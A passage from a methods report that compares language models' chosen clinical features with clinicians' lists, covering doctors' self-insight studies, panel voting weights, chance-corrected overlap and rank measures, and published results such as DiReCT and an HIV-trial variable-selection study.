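| Doctors | 33 | 34 | 12 |
| Average correlation between stated and used weights | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Average correlation between a doctor's first and repeat judgements | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Agreement between doctors' actual judgements | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Agreement between judgements predicted from used weights | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
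| Agreement between judgements predicted from stated weights | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The doctors' correlations of 0.66 to 0.69 are higher than the 0.54 that GPT-4o achieved before any training on reports. But the doctors had an advantage, because any doctor knows that cholesterol matters when prescribing a cholesterol drug, whereas GPT-4o's weights were random.

Doctors judged the first 30 cases again about ten months later, which is the human equivalent of unchanged repeats. On the cholesterol task, their new answers had little in common with their old ones, so some of the mismatch between stated and used weights must come from inconsistent judgements.

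For the cholesterol task, the last three rows matter most to anyone assembling a panel. If the doctors had followed their stated weights exactly, their agreement would have been 0.62, but their actual judgements agreed at only 0.25. So doctors on a panel can agree more in the features they list than in the decisions they make. The migraine task shows no such difference between stated and used weights, perhaps because one feature, attack frequency, dominated the decision.

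*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests that doctors who say a feature mattered may know that they paid attention to it without knowing how much it affected their judgements. In one experiment, 30 family doctors chose which information to look at before making each judgement. Their choices resembled their earlier ratings of importance, but not the weights inferred from their judgements. In another experiment, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own policies from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the weights they had stated than those the researchers had inferred.

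A clinicians' list is still a reasonable record of what doctors consider relevant, but it is poor evidence of what drives their decisions. A model that relies on features missing from the list may therefore not differ much from the doctors who wrote it. To find out, researchers would have to compare each feature's measured importance to the model with its weight inferred from doctors' judgements, and each doctor would have to judge a hundred or more cases. With real patients, the weights are also difficult to separate because the features are correlated, as *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* notes. Researchers also can't delete the invented patient's lactate and ask the same doctor again, because the doctor would remember the case.

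### Risk scores, guidelines and published cases

Researchers who can't recruit a panel can take a reference from existing medical sources. A validated risk score is the cheapest option and gives the same result every time. SCORE2, a European score for cardiovascular risk, uses age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure and two cholesterol measurements. Ferreira Santos and colleagues used ordinary code to calculate it for 20 patients from values that language models had extracted from the text. The resulting risk classes agreed with the cardiologists' at 0.85 to 0.90 on weighted kappa, far better than the pooled clinicians' classes did on the full set of 30. The high agreement isn't surprising, since the cardiologists were applying the guideline that uses the score.

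A score can leave out features that most doctors would name. Yeo and colleagues used SOFA, a score for organ failure, to mark which observations in a record were clinically severe. Of the invented patient's ten features, SOFA covers blood pressure, creatinine and urine output, but not lactate, respiratory rate or age. A model that put lactate first would therefore be marked down, even though it agreed with the clinicians. Yeo and colleagues accept that SOFA is a minimal stand-in for clinical relevance, partly because it treats each organ system separately. Researchers derived some other scores from patients' outcomes, as with a published model for preeclampsia. Matching such a score is closer to matching outcome-model importance than to matching doctors' opinions.

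Guidelines can be more specific to the patient. Under the European guideline, a condition such as previous cardiovascular disease puts a patient into a risk class without calculation, so the reference list for that patient could be a single item. Ten of the 30 invented patients fell under such exceptions. But a guideline helps only if it covers the decision, and it seldom ranks the features it mentions.

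Published case discussions, like the ones Lopez and colleagues used, give an expert's detailed reasoning about one patient. They have drawbacks as a reference because journals favour unusual cases, the discussion usually reflects one expert's approach, and a language model may have read it during training. They seem more useful for checking whether a panel has overlooked something than for replacing the panel.

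### Combining several clinicians' lists

If one expert chooses the list, the result depends heavily on who that expert is, as the range from 0.15 to 0.93 suggests. A majority list, containing every feature that more than half the clinicians chose, is more stable. A third option is a Delphi process, in which clinicians answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, usually for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, but the summary can pull later answers toward it, and an agreed list may hide how much the clinicians disagreed at first. Ferreira Santos and colleagues used a simpler procedure in which three cardiologists classified every patient independently, then settled their three disagreements by discussion. The answers from before any discussion are worth keeping, whichever procedure is used.

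Those first answers allow a researcher to weight each feature instead of simply including or excluding it:

weight = clinicians who chose the feature ÷ clinicians asked

Suppose ten clinicians each chose five features for the invented patient:

| Feature | Clinicians who chose it | Weight | On the model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Blood pressure | 9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Creatinine | 8 | 0.8 | Yes |
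| Urine output | 7 | 0.7 | No |
| Respiratory rate | 6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Age | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Heart rate | 2 | 0.2 | No |
| White cell count | 2 | 0.2 | No |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| Insurance type | 0 | 0 | No |

The majority list contains the same five features as the clinicians' original list. Judged by that list, the model was wrong to include age, but the weights show that half the clinicians would have included it too. With only ten clinicians, a weight near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the one-vote difference between age and respiratory rate is very little evidence of a real difference in how clinicians rate them.

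The weights of the model's five features add up to 3.8, which is the average number of features it shares with a clinician. Two clinicians share about 3.5 on average, and no list of five could average more than 4.0. The model therefore agrees with the clinicians slightly more than they agree with each other. This doesn't make it a better judge than they are, since any list of popular choices would score well.

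These weights measure how many clinicians chose a feature, not how important they thought it was. If all ten had put lactate fifth, it would still have a weight of 1.0. Clinicians could divide 100 points among the features instead, but this may add little information. Harries cites a study of doctors assessing rheumatoid arthritis in which equal weights predicted the judgements of 49 of the 89 doctors better than the doctors' own stated weights did.

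Votes should also record the direction of each feature's influence. In the cholesterol study, 30 of the 34 doctors said that smoking influenced them, which would give it a weight of 0.88 and make the doctors seem to nearly agree. Separate weights of 0.56 for "less likely to prescribe" and 0.32 for "more likely" would show the split. Finding groups of doctors who differ from their colleagues on several features at once requires each clinician's complete list, not just these weights. For example, doctors who were less likely to treat smokers also tended to be less likely to treat overweight patients.

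## Measuring overlap with the clinicians' list

The model and the clinicians each chose five of the ten features for the invented patient, and four are on both lists. Two random lists of five would share 2.5 features on average, so some of this overlap could be due to chance. Most common measures of overlap don't correct for chance, and some also depend on the order of the features or the length of the lists.

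The model's order was lactate, blood pressure, creatinine, respiratory rate, and age. The clinicians' order, ranked by votes, was lactate, blood pressure, creatinine, urine output, and respiratory rate.

### Precision, recall and the Jaccard index

The simplest measures count shared features:

precision = shared features ÷ features on the model's list

recall = shared features ÷ features on the clinicians' list

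Jaccard index = shared features ÷ features on either list

For the invented patient, precision and recall are both 4/5, or 0.80, and the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67. These are the same kinds of proportions as the faithfulness scores, but they use the clinicians' list instead of the measured effects.

Precision and recall are most useful when the lists differ in length. If the model had named only lactate, blood pressure and creatinine, precision would be 3/3 and recall 3/5. If it had named all ten features, precision would be 5/10 and recall 5/5. The Jaccard index would be 0.60 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, which doesn't show that the first list is too short and the second too long.

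When both lists have the same length *k*, precision and recall are equal. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, call this value feature agreement. They developed it as part of a family of measures for comparing methods such as LIME and SHAP, after interviewing 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement between two explanations. Of the 25, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 different directions of effect and 18 a different order. Their measures also work for comparing a model with clinicians:

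- *Feature agreement* is the share of the *k* places filled by features on both lists.
- *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position on both lists.
- *Sign agreement* counts it only if both lists give it the same direction.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same direction.

### Correction for chance

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed the usual correction for two lists of equal length. If the record has *n* features and the lists share *r* of their *k* features, then:

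chance-corrected overlap = (*r* − *k*² ÷ *n*) ÷ (*k* − *k*² ÷ *n*)

The term *k*² ÷ *n* is the number of features that two random lists would share on average. The score is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. The model's list scores (4 − 2.5) ÷ (5 − 2.5) = 0.60.

Ten features give 252 possible lists of five. Of these, 25 share exactly four features with the clinicians' list and one shares all five, so about 10% of random lists (26 of 252) would overlap with it at least as much as the model's does.

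The top five features by single removal were lactate, age, insurance type, blood pressure and respiratory rate. Three of them are on the clinicians' list, which gives a corrected overlap of 0.20. Half of all random lists of five would share at least three features with the clinicians' list. For this patient, the features the model named match the clinicians' choices more closely than the features that most changed its prediction.

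The corrected score depends heavily on how many features there were to choose from:

| Features to choose from | Average shared by random lists | Random lists sharing at least four | Corrected overlap for 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.17 | 100% | −0.20 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.03% | 0.77 |

With 40 fields, the probability that a random list matches four or more of the clinicians' choices is about 0.0003. But this assumes that a random list is equally likely to include any field, which is unrealistic if many fields are obviously irrelevant. Adding 30 fields such as eye colour to the invented record would raise the corrected overlap from 0.60 to 0.77 without making the model's choices any better.

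The row for six features shows the opposite problem. Few clinicians chose heart rate, white cell count, temperature or insurance type. If anyone with basic medical knowledge would rule those out, the real choice was five of the remaining six features, and any two lists would share at least four. The model's overlap with the clinicians' list would then be the lowest possible. It's best to decide which features are plausible before collecting any lists, and to report the score with and without the implausible ones.

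Chance correction can change the interpretation of published results in either direction. Krishna and colleagues compared top-five lists for a dataset with only seven features, where random lists would average 0.71 for feature agreement and 0.14 for rank agreement. They found somewhat higher values for feature agreement than for rank agreement, but part of that gap is expected by chance.

In *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model and several statistical methods each chose the 100 most useful of 1,908 diagnosis codes for predicting opioid use disorder. The language model's Jaccard index with the other lists was at most 0.156, which Ding and colleagues describe as relatively low. That maximum corresponds to 27 shared codes, while two random lists would share about five. After correcting for chance, the overlap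 is 0.23, so the agreement was modest but well above what random selection would produce.

The Jaccard index also tends to rise with list length, as Kuncheva shows with random lists. Two random lists of eight from the invented record would average 0.67, the same as the model's score with lists of five.

For lists of different lengths, Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, give a more general formula. If the lengths are *a* and *b*:

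corrected overlap = (*r* − *ab* ÷ *n*) ÷ (√(*ab*) − *ab* ÷ *n*)

The model that named only three features, all of them correct, would score (3 − 1.5) ÷ (3.87 − 1.5) = 0.63. It can't reach 1 because its list isn't identical to the clinicians' list.

Researchers should fix the list length in advance, since the score can jump from one length to the next. In Kuncheva's worked example of two rankings of ten features, the corrected overlap is 0.52 for the top three, 0.17 for the top four and 0.60 for the top five. Anyone who chose the length after seeing these figures could report either good or poor agreement.

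### Agreement weighted by votes

The vote weights from the earlier table give partial credit for features, such as age, that narrowly missed the majority list:

vote-weighted agreement = total weight of the model's features ÷ highest total possible for a list of that length

The model's five features have a total weight of 3.8 out of a possible 4.0, so its vote-weighted agreement is 0.95. If the model had listed insurance type instead of age, it would still share four features with the majority list, but its score would fall to 3.3 ÷ 4.0, or 0.83.

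A random list would average 0.63 on this measure, so scores tend to look high. The same kind of correction as before gives (3.8 − 2.5) ÷ (4.0 − 2.5) = 0.87 for the model's list and 0.53 for the version with insurance type.

The measure also favors popular choices. If seven clinicians belong to one school of thought and three to another, a model that agrees perfectly with the three will score worse than one that agrees with the seven, even if both schools are reasonable. Comparing the model with each clinician separately would show which clinicians it agrees with.

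### Rank correlation and its trap

Spearman and Kendall correlations compare the order of two rankings. Both run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same order. If there are *m* features with no ties, and *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks, then:

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*m*³ − *m*)

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

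Both work well when each side has ranked every feature. *LLM4CKD* (2026) uses Spearman correlation to compare language models' rankings of risk factors for kidney disease with a trained neural network's ranking. In the invented record, the clinicians' votes and the effects of removing one feature at a time both cover all ten features, and their Spearman correlation is 0.28. Insurance type, which ranks last by votes but third by effect, accounts for about two-fifths of the squared differences in rank.

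Short lists are harder to compare by rank because some features appear on only one of them. One option is to use only the shared features. The model and the clinicians put their four shared features in the same order, so both correlations are 1, even though the model missed urine output. Four features would be in the same order by chance one time in 24. With only two shared features, the correlation could only be 1 or −1.

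The other common option is to give every missing feature the rank just after the end of the list, which is six for a top-five list. Together, the model and the clinicians named six features, which form 15 pairs. Thirteen pairs are in the same order on both lists and two are in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is 11/15, or 0.73. Spearman's ρ is 0.83.

Now suppose that the two lists have nothing in common. Together they contain ten features, which form 45 pairs:

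- In 25 pairs, one feature comes from each list. Each list ranks its own feature higher and gives the other rank six, so every one of these pairs is in the opposite order.
- In 10 pairs, both features come from the first list. They are tied at rank six on the second.
- In the last 10 pairs, both features come from the second list and are tied on the first.

Kendall's tau-b, the version that adjusts for ties, removes each list's tied pairs from the denominator:

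τ-b = (0 − 25) ÷ √((45 − 10) × (45 − 10)) = −25 ÷ 35 ≈ −0.71

In a record with 40 fields, a correlation of −0.71 doesn't mean that the model considers the clinicians' most important features the least important. Two random lists of five would share no features 49% of the time, and the lists don't show how the model would rank the clinicians' features against the other 30 fields. In the ten-feature record, two lists with no features in common are opposites, because each side's top five is the other's bottom five. The correlation is −0.71 in both cases, but the chance-corrected overlap is −0.14 with 40 fields and −1 with ten.

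With this convention, the average tau-b for two random top-five lists is about −0.28 with ten fields and −0.60 with 40, so a mildly negative correlation can mean better agreement than chance. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) uses the same convention in a disagreement score for predictions of kidney injury.

In *Comparing Top k Lists*, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) measure distance instead of correlation, which avoids implying that the lists are opposed. Their Kendall distance counts the pairs of features that the two lists rank in opposite order. When both features in a pair are missing from one list, their order in that list is unknown, so the pair adds a penalty of 0 (optimistic) or ½ (neutral). With the neutral penalty, the distance is 2 for the model's and clinicians' lists, 10 for two lists with the same five features in reverse order,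 and 35 for two lists with no features in common.

Tau-b ranks the last two cases in the opposite order, giving −1 to the reversed lists and −0.71 to the lists with no features in common. The distance seems more sensible here, since a model that names all five of the clinicians' features in the wrong order is surely closer to their list than one that names none.

Researchers who still want a correlation should say which version they used. Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that tau-a suits comparisons with a reference ranking, while tau-b suits two rankings when neither is the reference. For the lists with no features in common, tau-a is −25/45, or about −0.56.

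Rank agreement, from the family described by Krishna and colleagues, can fall sharply when a single feature moves. The invented lists score 3/5 because respiratory rate is fourth on one and fifth on the other. If lactate were first on one list and last on the other, with the remaining features in the same order, every feature would have a different position and rank agreement would be 0. For features that both sides have ranked, Krishna and colleagues also define pairwise rank agreement, the share of pairs in the same order. It is less sensitive to such shifts, but random orders would score 0.50 on average.

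### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced a measure for rankings that are incomplete or share only some items. Rank-biased overlap compares the lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top. If *A*(*d*) is the share of features in common among the first *d* on each list, then:

RBO = (1 − *p*) × sum over depths *d* of *p*^(*d* − 1) × *A*(*d*)

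The persistence *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. Lists with nothing in common score 0 rather than receiving a negative correlation.

For the invented patient, the agreement is 1 at the first three depths, 3/4 at the fourth and 4/5 at the fifth. The sum should continue to greater depths, but the lists stop there, so the usual estimate keeps agreement at 4/5 from then on. With *p* = 0.8, the score is 0.89.

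Order has a large effect on rank-biased overlap. If the model had put age first instead of last, the lists would still share four features, but the score would fall to 0.57. This sensitivity to order is useful if a doctor is likely to read only the first item or two.

The choice of *p* also changes the score of the invented lists, from 0.97 with *p* = 0.5 to 0.85 with *p* = 0.9. At 0.9, 59% of the weight falls beyond depth five, where neither the model nor the clinicians listed anything. That value may be reasonable for pages of search results, but for top-five lists it may be simpler to average the agreement over the five depths, which gives 0.91 here. Fagin and colleagues describe a similar approach that cuts both lists at each depth and combines the differences.

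Neither version corrects for chance. With *p* = 0.8, random lists would score 0.34 on average for the ten-feature record and 0.08 for a record with 40 features.

We also need a rule for ties. In the earlier example with weights, the model gave respiratory rate and age 10 points each, so either could be fourth. Breaking ties alphabetically would put tied features in the same order on both lists and make the lists look more similar than they are. Corsi and Urbano give a version that averages over all possible orders of the tied features, which makes sense if a tie means the true order is unknown. The tie makes no difference for this patient because neither feature is among the clinicians' first four.

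### Directions and weights

Two people can both list a feature while disagreeing about what it does, as the doctors in the cholesterol study did about smoking. Agreement in direction is:

shared features with the same direction ÷ shared features

If the model's and clinicians' five-feature lists share four features, and both say that all four raised the risk, the score is 4/4. Sign agreement, as Krishna and colleagues define it, divides by the length of the list and gives 4/5. A score of 4/5 could mean that one feature was missing or that it was present with the wrong direction, and the second is usually the more serious problem. Dividing by the number of shared features distinguishes these cases, but that number has to be reported with the score because 1/1 is much weaker evidence than 40/40.

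As with measured directions, a high score means little unless some of the features lowered the risk.

Weights are harder to compare. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought importance values from different explanation methods were not directly comparable. Points from a clinician and a model may also not be directly comparable unless both get the same instructions, such as to divide 100 points among the features.

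In the earlier example, the clinician who had never seen the model's predictions gave the same points as the model, except that 10 went to urine output instead of age. The easiest measure to explain is the number of points in common, found by taking the smaller of the two weights for each feature and adding them up. In this example, the clinician and the model have 90 of 100 points in common.

Researchers also use the Pearson correlation, which is 0.94 over the ten features, and cosine similarity:

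cosine similarity = sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²)

where *a* and *b* are the two weights for each feature. The cosine similarity is 0.96. But a model that gave all ten features 10 points each, and so said nothing about which mattered more, would score 0.61. When weights can't be negative, cosine similarity can't be either, and moderate values mean little. The Pearson correlation doesn't have this problem, although lactate can dominate it, as it did in the comparison with measured effects.

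Combining several measures into one score makes the result harder to interpret. *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* (Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights implied by eight language models' predictions with those of a published risk model. It combined five measures of agreement into a score from 0 to 1, and the language models scored between 0.59 and 0.82.

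Cristofor and colleagues' published figures are consistent only if a correlation of 0 counts as 0.5 in the combined score. A language model with no correlation and half the directions right would then score about 0.44, so 0.59 is much closer to no agreement than it appears. They sensibly report every component and call the combined score exploratory. They also counted how many of the top eight predictors, out of 22, each language model shared with the risk model. The lowest count was three, and two random lists would share 2.9 on average.

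### Related features and near-synonyms

The clinicians listed both creatinine and urine output, while the model listed only creatinine. If both features reflect kidney function, it is debatable whether the model missed anything.

One approach is to merge related features before comparing the lists. With the two kidney features merged, the record has nine items. The model listed five of them, including all four that the clinicians listed. Recall rises from 0.80 to 1, and the corrected overlap rises from 0.60 to 0.79.

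Bommert and Rahnenführer recommend another approach: similar features can stand in for each other, but each feature can be matched only once. If one list has creatinine and the other has urine output, the pair counts as a match. For the invented patient, the model's creatinine has already matched the clinicians' creatinine, so urine output remains unmatched. The overlap stays at four features, but random lists now share slightly more (2.65 on average) because they can also match through the substitute.

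| Treatment of the kidney features | Model's stated list | Top five by single removal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Interchangeable, one to one | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| One group | 0.79 | 0.35 |

The figures are corrected overlaps with the clinicians' list. For the last figure, removing the two kidney features together has the second-largest effect, after removing lactate.

Grouping seems right for testing whether the model considered the kidneys at all, and one-to-one matching for testing whether it named as much of the relevant information as the clinicians did. One-to-one matching also stops a long list from gaining too much credit. If a record contained systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure and a clinician wrote "blood pressure", a model that listed all three would get credit for only one match, whereas some older measures would count all three.

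Related features can also distort the clinicians' list. Suppose five of the ten clinicians chose creatinine but not urine output, and the other five did the reverse. Neither feature would reach a majority, although all ten wanted to include kidney function. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) describes the same problem, called vote splitting, in statistical methods that choose features. It also warns that grouping features gives misleading results when the groups are wrong, and that applies here too.

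Statistical correlation isn't a safe basis for the groups. Lactate and blood pressure may be closely correlated in patients with shock, but a doctor wouldn't treat them as the same information. Broad groups also lose detail. Ding and colleagues shortened diagnosis codes to their first three characters. This made the data easier to handle but, as they acknowledge, can merge distinct conditions.

The matching rules described earlier are enough to handle near-synonyms, as long as they are applied the same way to the model's words and the clinicians'. Both the rules and the groups should be settled before anyone sees an overlap score.

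### Pooled scores and individual patients

A study can calculate overlap for each patient and average the results, or it can combine the lists into one ranking for the model and one for the clinicians and compare the two. Combining the lists reduces noise, but it measures whether the model and the clinicians agree on which features matter overall rather than for each patient.

In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), seven models answered a survey while playing the role of 137 physicians. The models' pooled rankings of preventive services had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 with real physicians' rankings. This is good evidence that the models and physicians have similar general priorities, but it doesn't show whether they would choose the same services for a particular patient.

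Pooled lists can match perfectly even when the lists for individual patients differ. Suppose the model and the clinicians always agree on lactate, blood pressure, creatinine and respiratory rate. For patients with an abnormal temperature, the clinicians add temperature and the model adds age. For everyone else, the clinicians add age and the model adds temperature. If the two groups are the same size, the model and the clinicians each list temperature for half the patients, so the pooled frequencies are identical even though they never both list temperature for the same patient.

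A useful check is to compare the model's list for each patient with the clinicians' list for a different, randomly chosen patient. If the overlap is just as high, the agreement comes from features that both the model and the clinicians list for nearly everyone. In this example, the average overlap would rise from 4 to about 4.5, which would mean that when the model changed its list from patient to patient, it tended to move away from the clinicians' choices.

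This check also gives a stricter baseline than random lists, because it accounts for how often the model and the clinicians choose each feature. However, it only works if the clinicians made a separate list for each patient.

### Uncertainty and agreement between clinicians

One patient's score is weak evidence because, even with random lists, the corrected overlap for a single patient in the ten-feature record has a standard deviation of 0.33. Averaging over 50 patients reduces the standard error to about 0.05.

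Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in a real study by resampling patients, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Calculate the corrected overlap for each patient, averaging over the model's repeated lists and over clinicians.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the patients, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the average overlap for this sample.
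4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling must keep all the lists for one patient together, because ten lists from the model about the same patient are not independent evidence. When two models are compared, each resample should contain the same patients for both, and the interval should be for the difference between the models.

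Resampling only the patients treats the clinicians as fixed, so the interval doesn't show how much the result might change with a different panel. If three clinicians reviewed all 50 patients, their personal habits would affect every list. Resampling the clinicians as well helps when there are enough of them, but three is too few to estimate how much doctors in general vary.

*MedCaseAgent* (2026), for example, reports results without this step. It compares a language model's ratings of case reports with clinicians' ratings, and the two agreed on factual accuracy in 23 of 30 assessments. The paper notes that its figures don't account for repeated cases and clinicians. Even if all 30 assessments were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 59% to 88%.

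The interval shows how precisely the overlap is estimated, but to judge whether the overlap is high, we also need to know how well clinicians agree with each other. In the invented example, two clinicians share about 3.5 features on average, which is a corrected overlap of 0.40. The model and a clinician share 3.8 on average, which is a corrected overlap of 0.52. These two scores can be compared fairly because both come from comparing individual lists. The model's score of 0.60 with the majority list should not be compared directly with the clinicians' 0.40, because combining ten opinions removes much of the individual variation.

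Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) show in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* that for lists of equal length, the average corrected overlap within a group equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters. They also give confidence intervals that work when the group is reasonably large. They cite a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent. To be excellent on that scale, a model would have to agree with these clinicians far better than they agree with each other, so the clinicians' own agreement is the more useful benchmark.

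*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reports that agreement on 50 ethical cases varied widely from pair to pair. Two physicians chose the same action in 38% to 82% of the cases, and a physician and a language model did so in 28% to 76%. Each model's answer was the majority choice from ten runs, while each physician answered once. Using a single run from each model would have been a fairer comparison, because taking a majority reduces chance variation.

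### Which measures to report

The table shows the scores for the invented patient next to the average for random lists of five features. For cosine similarity, the baseline instead assigns the same weights to features at random.

| Measure | Model and clinicians | Random average |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Chance-corrected overlap | 0.60 | 0 |
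| Vote-weighted agreement | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Rank agreement | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Kendall's tau-b, missing features at rank six | 0.73 | −0.28 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.96 | 0.38 |

Most studies need only a few of these measures. The main result should be the chance-corrected overlap, calculated for each patient and averaged, with an interval from resampling patients. Studies should also report the number of shared features, the lengths of the lists and the number of fields, so that readers can see what "4 of 5" means and recalculate the score if they disagree about which fields were plausible candidates. The benchmark is the same score calculated between pairs of clinicians.

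If the lists vary in length, precision and recall are worth adding because they show whether the model lists too many features or too few. Agreement in direction is also worth adding when both the model and the clinicians gave directions, since overlap can't show when they chose the same feature but disagreed about the direction of its effect. Vote-weighted agreement is a good second measure when the panel was divided.

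Scoring the order of the features is worthwhile only if the researchers asked for a ranking and the ranking will affect what doctors do. For short lists, rank-biased overlap is then better than a correlation, as long as the researchers fix *p* in advance and report the average score for random rankings. Publishing the lists takes very little work and lets others try different groups, lengths and measures.

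## How closely models' feature weights match medical references

Studies in which a language model and clinicians choose the important features for the same patients are hard to find, but two come close. In one, physicians marked the findings in hospital notes that supported a diagnosis, and the best model's findings overlapped with theirs by 0.39 on the Jaccard index. In the other, experts chose variables for a statistical analysis, and the best models found about nine in ten of them, but only by listing nearly two-thirds of the available variables.

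Other studies use a different reference: the reasons in published case reports, a validated risk score, or a statistical model trained on patient outcomes. Even these comparisons are recent. In kidney disease screening, for example, *LLM4CKD* states that researchers had not yet systematically examined how well language models' feature importance, trained models' rankings and known risk factors match.

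### Findings that physicians marked in hospital notes

In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) had nine physicians annotate 511 notes from a US hospital database. For each note, a physician marked the findings that led to the final diagnosis, explained why each one mattered, and recorded which step of the diagnosis it supported. Three senior experts checked the annotations. The average note had 8.5 marked findings.

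The language models received the notes without the final diagnosis, and a chart of the steps doctors take to narrow down each disease. They had to pick out the relevant findings and reach a diagnosis.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.0% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.6% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
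| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo therefore picked out roughly four of the physicians' eight or nine findings, and added about as many that they had not marked. Llama 3 70B found slightly more of the physicians' findings by listing far more in total. Diagnostic accuracy is a poor guide to how closely a model's findings match a physician's. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were equally accurate but differed a lot in overlap. Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same overlap, though their accuracy differed by 15 percentage points.

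Even when GPT-4 Turbo and the physician marked the same finding, they gave matching explanations and linked it to the same diagnosis only 48% of the time. In one case of bleeding in the brain, GPT-4 Turbo cited a brief loss of vision as evidence of a stroke caused by a blocked artery, whereas the physician used it only as a reason to suspect some kind of stroke. GPT-4 Turbo treated the decisive finding, a pool of blood deep in the brain, as less important, and its diagnosis was wrong. Counting only shared features would have missed most of this disagreement.

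The physicians had an advantage because they knew the final diagnosis and were marking the evidence for it. A model that settled on a different diagnosis would pick different findings. Each note has a single agreed set of marks, so we can't tell how closely a second physician would have matched it. Without that benchmark, 0.39 could be poor or fairly good. The models are more than two years old, and newer ones would probably do better.

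A language model, Llama 3 8B, determined which findings matched. Its results agreed with those of three physicians about 89% of the time. That is good enough for comparing models, but the disagreements add some noise to every score.

In the study's one small test of behaviour, the physicians added a plausible finding to each of 73 notes because the evidence for the diagnosis was incomplete. GPT-4 Turbo gave the correct diagnosis for 33% of these notes without the addition and 55% with it. Some of its diagnoses evidently depended on the kind of finding that physicians consider necessary, although the added findings may point to the diagnosis unusually strongly.

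The measure that Wang and colleagues call "faithfulness" scores how well a model's findings, explanations and diagnoses match the physicians', which this report calls agreement with clinicians. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues for scoring faithfulness separately from the completeness and correctness of a model's reasons.

### Variables that experts chose for an HIV trial

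Li and Wei (*SurroPilot*, 2026) compared models with experts on a task where the choices were fixed and easy to count. They used data from ACTG175, a large trial of HIV drugs, to study whether an early rise in immune cells could stand in for longer-term results. Such an analysis has to adjust for differences between patients, and experts chose ten variables to adjust for, including age, weight and the number of immune cells at the start. The models received a description of the dataset, which had 24 candidate variables, and chose which ones to adjust for in each of 100 separate runs.

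The last column below is the chance-corrected overlap, estimated from the average precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 | About 0 |

GPT-5.4's lists included an average of 8.8 of the experts' ten variables, a recall of 0.88. But its lists averaged about 15 variables, and a random list of that length would include 6.4 of the ten on average. Qwen named only four or five variables, most of which the experts had also chosen. The gap between the two models is much smaller after correcting for chance than it is in raw recall. Llama-3 did no better than picking variables at random.

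GPT-5.4 was more reliable on the two variables that Li and Wei considered essential, naming each in 92% of runs. Li and Wei also report that GPT-5.4-nano named both in 89% of runs, but 89% is the average of its rates for the two variables. It can't have named both that often, because it named one of them in only 83% of runs.

They conclude that the best models identify important variables about as reliably as human experts. But the study has only one expert list, so it doesn't show how reliably a second group of experts would reproduce that list. The experts also drew on published research, which may have been in the models' training data.

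This is still a different question from why a model gave a patient a risk of 0.60. A variable can be worth adjusting for in a trial without being a good reason to expect a particular patient to die. Li and Wei also do not say that their experts were clinicians. A proper comparison with clinicians would not be hard to run. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 25 unpaid US physicians worked through 50 cases in an online survey that took about an hour. That study compared ethical values, but the same survey could have asked each physician for five features.

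### Reasons in published case reports

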